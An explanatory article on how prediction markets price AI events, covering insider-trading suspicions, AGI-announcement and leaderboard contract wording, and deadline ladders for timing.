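| About June 23 | | Polymarket: 17% by July 1 |
| June 24 | No public news | Polymarket: reported jump from 15% to 60% in about an hour; 65% by July 1 that evening |
| June 26 | US lets some organizations use Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards | |
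| June 30 | US lifts the controls | |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | Polymarket: 99% by July 3 |

The deadline for Kalshi's "before July 1" contract passed a day too early, so people who bought "Yes" at 57 cents should have lost their money, while "Yes" buyers of the July 10 or July 17 contracts should have won. Polymarket's deadline was 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title, so its July 1 contract should have paid and its June 30 contract should not have. The partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26 didn't count because Polymarket's rules excluded private access. Anyone who bought the July 1 contract at 15 cents and held it would have collected more than six times the stake.

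Some observers suspected that insiders were behind the jump, and the timing fits. On June 27 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source close to the situation saying that the limits could come off within days, so some people outside the government evidently knew by then that the talks were going well. An official, an Anthropic employee or a reporter who had spoken to one of them might already have known on June 24. Prices for contracts with other deadlines are also consistent with a tip. In the 24 hours to that evening, the July 31 contract rose 23 points and the August 31 contract 18, while the June 26 contract slipped slightly. Traders had become more confident of a return soon, but not within the next two days.

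However, the price before the jump may have been too low. On June 20 FutureSearch (2026), the forecasting company that Dan Schwarz runs, used public facts to estimate a median return date of July 2, citing several days of easing tension between Anthropic and the government. If that estimate was sound, the chance of a return by July 1 was not far below 50%, and a trader with no inside knowledge had good reason to buy at 15 cents. The contract had also fallen by about 60 points in the eight days before the jump, so a large swing was not unusual.

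Even a real insider couldn't have been sure of the date on June 24, since the government lifted the controls only six days later. Polymarket's July 3 contract seems to have opened on June 30, and it was at about 24 cents that day before it rose to 99. Either traders had become much less confident of a quick return since June 24, or the first price in a new contract meant very little. Nobody has publicly shown who bought on June 24 or why, and no one can tell from the prices alone.

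The same evening illustrates how hard it is to correct a price that looks wrong. The June 30 contract seemed to have been overlooked. It stood at 41 cents, 24 points below the July 1 contract, and people had traded only $40 of it since it opened. At the displayed prices, a trader could have bought "Yes" for June 30 at 41 cents and "No" for July 1 at 35 cents. The pair would have cost 76 cents and paid $1 unless access came back on July 1 itself. Access did come back that day, so the pair would have paid nothing.

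Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the odds on a return by August were too high. One argument against this was that Anthropic expected to have identity checks ready around July 8, according to FutureSearch. It could then have readmitted Americans even with the controls in place, and Polymarket's rules would have counted that as a return. The outcome doesn't prove Mowshowitz wrong. The August 31 contract stood at 93 cents on the evening of June 24, but a return would still have been likely if its true chance had been only 75%.

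### Insiders at AI companies

In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, mainly over bets on subjects other than AI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he used confidential company data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, under the name AlphaRaccoon, and made about $1.2 million. No court has ruled on these allegations.

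The case centered on bets on Google's annual search rankings, including whether the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of the year. But Gizmodo's *Polymarket User Accused of $1 Million Insider Trade on Google Search Markets* reported that the same account had also made over $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention that bet.

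Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges on September 2, and the motion still appears to be pending. They don't outright deny that he made money from internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, that American law doesn't apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign exchange, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

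The same federal prosecutors have also charged a former special forces soldier with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. The soldier has pleaded not guilty. In October a judge was still considering whether the bet was insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet on Nicolas*).

Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called betting on confidential information "a serious breach of our policies", according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*. It also said he had found the material with a tool available to all employees. If so, many other employees could have placed the same bets, and a policy against such bets is hard to enforce when traders use pseudonyms.

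Bets about OpenAI have also raised suspicions of insider trading. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by December 13. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing doesn't prove insider trading, since people who follow the company closely may have guessed the date.

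If insiders trade, the odds become more accurate, but often too late to be much use. AlphaRaccoon bet on Google's search rankings just before Google published them, so anyone who checked the odds earlier saw a price that didn't yet reflect the inside information.

Insiders can also move a price with little money of their own, because other traders copy them. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes this copying in Polymarket's contracts on military action. Accounts that the researchers suspected of inside knowledge earned an average return of 132%, while the biggest traders lost 2%. Around the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, big traders and automated accounts bought heavily into positions that the suspected insiders had taken first. If traders in AI contracts behave the same way, a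 manipulator could open a new account and place a sudden, confident bet, and the copiers' trades would then cause much of the price movement.

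## Do the contracts measure what they are quoted for?

Even an accurate price from a busy market that nobody has manipulated can mislead readers if the contract pays on something other than what the headline describes. This happens often with AI because people want to know how capable the systems are or which company is ahead, and nobody can settle those questions to everyone's satisfaction by December 31. So the exchanges list contracts on related events that are easier to check.

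### AGI as an announcement

Polymarket's AGI contract for 2026 pays "Yes" if OpenAI, or someone who officially speaks for it, says by the end of the year that the company has built AGI. The rule, which Struct reproduces, has no definition of AGI and no test of the system. Kalshi's rule, as Solflare gives it, is one sentence to the same effect. Polymarket's price of about 12% in June was therefore the chance that OpenAI would say it had built AGI:

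chance of an announcement = (chance of AGI × chance that OpenAI announces it) + (chance of no AGI × chance that OpenAI announces it anyway)

Two traders with very different views of the technology can both price the contract at 12%. One might give OpenAI a 50% chance of building AGI in time, a 20% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 4% chance of announcing it if it doesn't. The other might give OpenAI only a 4% chance of building AGI, but a 60% chance of announcing it if it does and a 10% chance of claiming it prematurely if it doesn't.

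OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Fortune, 2025). The contract pays if OpenAI announces AGI, whether or not its systems meet that definition. OpenAI has also had commercial reasons to make or avoid an announcement. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. Announcing AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best work, which would have given OpenAI something to gain but probably started a fight with its biggest backer. The two companies have since dropped that condition, which may well have changed the odds of an announcement without changing what the models can do.

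On September 3, 2026, OpenAI came close enough to announcing AGI to test the markets' wording. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that when asked whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival, he replied, "I think it might be about this model". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

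"No" seems the better reading, because the rule requires OpenAI to announce that it "has created" AGI, and Brockman passed up a direct invitation to do so. People holding "Yes" could still argue that a company's president is an official representative, and that welcoming the public to an era implies it has begun.

But Polymarket's rule also allows for a consensus of credible reporting, and the reports differed. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brockman had made the claim. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) described only the beginning of an era. Siegler's verdict was "yes-ish", and he thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists multiple sources for the contract and no rule for settling disagreements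 between them. It is unclear how the price moved after the briefing, or whether anyone proposed a payout.

### How a dispute would run

A proposal to resolve the contract as "Yes" because of Brockman's remarks might have had to come from an approved account, since ClearMarket lists the contract's proposers as "whitelisted". If traders holding "No" had objected, and someone had then objected to the second proposal, holders of the UMA token would have voted on whether his remarks met the rule.

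Voters stake tokens and lose them if they vote with the losing side, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten. This discourages careless voting, but it also gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect most others to choose, even if they read the rule differently. A vote against "Yes" in September might not have settled the market, since OpenAI still had almost four months to make a plainer announcement. On Kalshi, staff would have decided instead of voters. They would have had less reason to consider how the press described the briefing, because Kalshi's rule names only OpenAI as its source.

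Voters can also get the facts wrong because the facts aren't public yet. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any. It resolved "No", but the company later disclosed that it had sold some within the period. An AI company could use a system privately for months before announcing it, and traders who correctly bet that it existed could still lose.

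Resolving an AGI contract on an announcement is probably better than the alternatives. If a panel of experts decided whether a system was AGI, traders would be betting on the panel's opinions, while an announcement at least has a date and a public record. But careful wording can't anticipate everything. Alexander considers a contract that would pay if something prevented Iran's supreme leader from fulfilling his duties, and wonders whether half an hour stuck in an elevator would count. Because thousands of contracts resolve each month, he expects at least one to depend on a case like that.

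The exchanges publish their rules, so a reporter can quote them. "Traders see a 12% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI this year" is accurate and only slightly longer than "a 12% chance of AGI this year".

### "Best" as first place on a leaderboard

Polymarket's contract on the best AI model at the end of August 2025 paid on the company whose model had the highest score on the Arena leaderboard at noon Eastern time on August 31. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* gives the full rule. The contract used scores with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, turned off. Ties went to the company that came first alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI.

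Style control mattered as soon as OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* reported that the model held the top spot on Arena's text leaderboard, and Wildeford's *GPT-5* gave it a slight edge over Google's Gemini. Yet Google's odds of finishing August in first place rose from about 25% to about 80%, according to a commenter reading a graph in a Hacker News discussion, *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*. The reported ranking used style control, but the bets were decided by the ranking without it, where another commenter gave the scores as 1471 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1462 for GPT-5.

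The article under discussion had used the graph to argue that bettors were unimpressed by GPT-5. Its author took the odds to mean that traders expected Google to announce Gemini 3 that month, but revised the article after a commenter pointed out that Gemini 2.5 already led on the measure that decided the contract. Before GPT-5's release, traders had apparently expected OpenAI to take first place. Once they saw its score, they knew Google would win unless another company beat Gemini 2.5 within about three weeks.

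On Arena's scale, a nine-point lead means that voters comparing the two models would choose Gemini's answer about 51% of the time. But a small lead can justify a high probability if little is likely to change before the deadline, just as a football team one goal ahead in the last minute is very likely to win. According to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, a Kalshi trader missed this when he saw a tie on the leaderboard that month and wondered why the odds were so lopsided.

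On August 28, PYMNTS reported that Kalshi gave Gemini a 58% chance of leading at the end of the year, against 19% for ChatGPT. Polymarket had Google at 66% and OpenAI at 16%. These prices also reflected what traders expected each company to release over the next four months, so style control can't fully explain them. PYMNTS says Kalshi would by default have treated a tie as a "No", so a tie could have paid differently on the two exchanges.

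The odds measure which company's model is likely to rank first, so they would stay the same if every company's models improved equally. Yet Kalshi's spokesman told PYMNTS that its markets were a "source of truth on the likelihood of all events, including AI model progress". Many experts also distrust Arena, the test used for the ranking. Wildeford argues that typical Arena voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one. Other tests produced different winners that August. GPT-5 trailed xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the Center for AI Safety put GPT-5 first, while Wildeford, using independently measured scores, put it behind Claude Opus 4.1.

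Polymarket offered a parallel contract for September 2025 with style control on, which attracted much less money. Google won it, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*. Google also won the October contract with style control off, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*. The style control setting can therefore decide the result when two models are close, as they were in August, and make no difference a few weeks later.

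The rules have changed since then. Struct records that contracts for December 2025 still used the score. By August 2026, Polymarket was using Arena's rank instead. Arena has traditionally given models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically, so ties are common. According to Orrery's *Will Google have the best Text-to-Video AI*, a similar contract for October 2026 broke ties first by leaderboard order, then alphabetically. The contract also excluded any model that Arena had marked "AutoEval", even if it had a rank, so the model at the top of the leaderboard might not win.

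In Polymarket's 2026 market *Best AI model on August 31?*, traders bet on a model instead of a company. At one point they gave claude-opus-5-high a 53% chance and claude-opus-5-max 45%. Both names appear to refer to settings of the same Anthropic model, and traders were almost certain that Anthropic would win. Anyone who saw only the 53% might have thought rival companies were in a close race.

Late in 2025 the newsletter The Deep View ran a story about Kalshi's "best AI" contract under the headline *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race*. The bet was much narrower than the headline suggested because the contract measured "best" by the leaderboard, as the story went on to say.

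### Laws and releases

The wording of a contract on legislation can be even more open to interpretation. In April 2026, Polymarket's odds of a "data center moratorium" were about 97%. That would be astonishing for a national ban on new data centers but unremarkable for a pause in one state or county. Anyone who quotes the price needs to add who has to impose the moratorium and whether it has to take effect.

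Polymarket's 27% chance of an "AI safety bill" has the same problem. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI-based therapy, as the Center for AI Safety reported. A federal version of that ban would protect patients, and plenty of people would call it a safety law, but it would do nothing about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which is what many readers of AI news would take "AI safety" to mean. Congress might also put a few paragraphs on testing AI models into a huge defence bill. Whether either law counted would depend on the contract's definition. A trader might buy "Yes" because the definition was broad, while a reader took the price as a sign that strict regulation was coming.

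Contracts on new models usually have more detailed rules. Struct reproduces the rules for one on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by August 15, 2025. For it to resolve Yes, OpenAI had to make the model available to the general public. An open beta or a rolling waitlist that anyone could join would count, but a closed beta would not. The model had to be named GPT-5 or be a recognized successor to GPT-4, and the rules excluded GPT-4.5 by name.

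A bet on a model's release is thus partly a bet on what the company will call it. Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered several earlier models for the GPT-5 name, and he thinks o1, a reasoning model from 2024, would have been the most sensible choice. If OpenAI had done that, "GPT-5" would have arrived many months sooner with no change in the technology.

Astra shows why the rule on public access matters too. OpenAI announced its release on September 3, but International Business Times reported that only a limited number of organizations would get it at first, and ChatGPT subscribers and developers would follow soon. That first stage would not have counted under the GPT-5 contract's wording. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), an August article on the odds of Astra's release, left out this distinction and said that contracts would settle on the release date OpenAI gave. Some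 traders lost money because of the same strict rules on dates and access when Claude Fable 5 returned one day after a deadline.

Lower odds of a release can be a sign of a more capable model. In July, traders gave Astra a 78% chance of coming out by the end of September. On August 7, OpenAI said it had slowed the release because of cybersecurity risks and that it couldn't rule out the model having critical hacking abilities. By August 19, the odds had fallen to 72%. If the announcement caused the fall, a reader who took the odds as a measure of OpenAI's technical progress would have wrongly concluded that progress had slowed.

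### Whether and when

Every contract with a deadline combines two questions, whether an event will happen and when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates them using "deadline ladders", groups of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, traders gave a strike a 20% chance by February 28, 63% by March 31 and 75% by the end of the year. The 75% is their estimate of whether a strike would happen in 2026. Dividing 20 by 75 shows that, if one did, traders thought there was about a 27% chance it would come by February 28.

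The researchers scored each ladder by the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, which splits exactly into two parts. Using just those three deadlines, the score for Iran is

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or about −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9.

A perfect forecast scores zero, so traders were much less accurate about when a strike would happen than about whether one would. Someone who saw only the 20% would have thought traders considered a strike unlikely.

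Across 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in prices was about timing. They also examined 208 unscheduled events that did happen. One day before the first report, prices were on the right side of 50% for only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions they checked, which had publicly known dates. Polymarket has advertised 90.4% accuracy a month before contracts resolve, which is less impressive given that always predicting "No" would have been right for 74% of its settled yes-or-no contracts.

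None of these ladders was about AI, but the same distinction applies to AI contracts. A "best AI model" contract resembles a central-bank decision, since everyone knows when the leaderboard will be checked. An AGI announcement or a surprise release is more like a military strike, whose timing a few people control and may keep secret. Polymarket's August odds of an Astra release were 59% by September 15 and 72% by the end of September, which didn't show which week was most likely. Myriad, another exchange, priced the week of August 31 to September 6 separately at 39%, and OpenAI announced the release that week. One success doesn't show that Myriad's traders knew more, but their price was more useful for planning around the date.

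Kalshi's ladder on AGI can be read in the same way. The right-hand column shows what the prices in early April 2026 would have been if traders had believed in the 44% chance of an announcement before 2030 but had no idea when it would come, and so assigned the same risk to each remaining day.

| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi's price | Price with no view on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 11% |
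| Before 2028 | 26% | 24% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 44% |

Traders leaned only slightly toward an early announcement. Most of the 15% for 2026 therefore came from their belief that OpenAI had at least a fair chance of announcing AGI before 2030. It was weak evidence that anyone expected something to happen in 2026 in particular.
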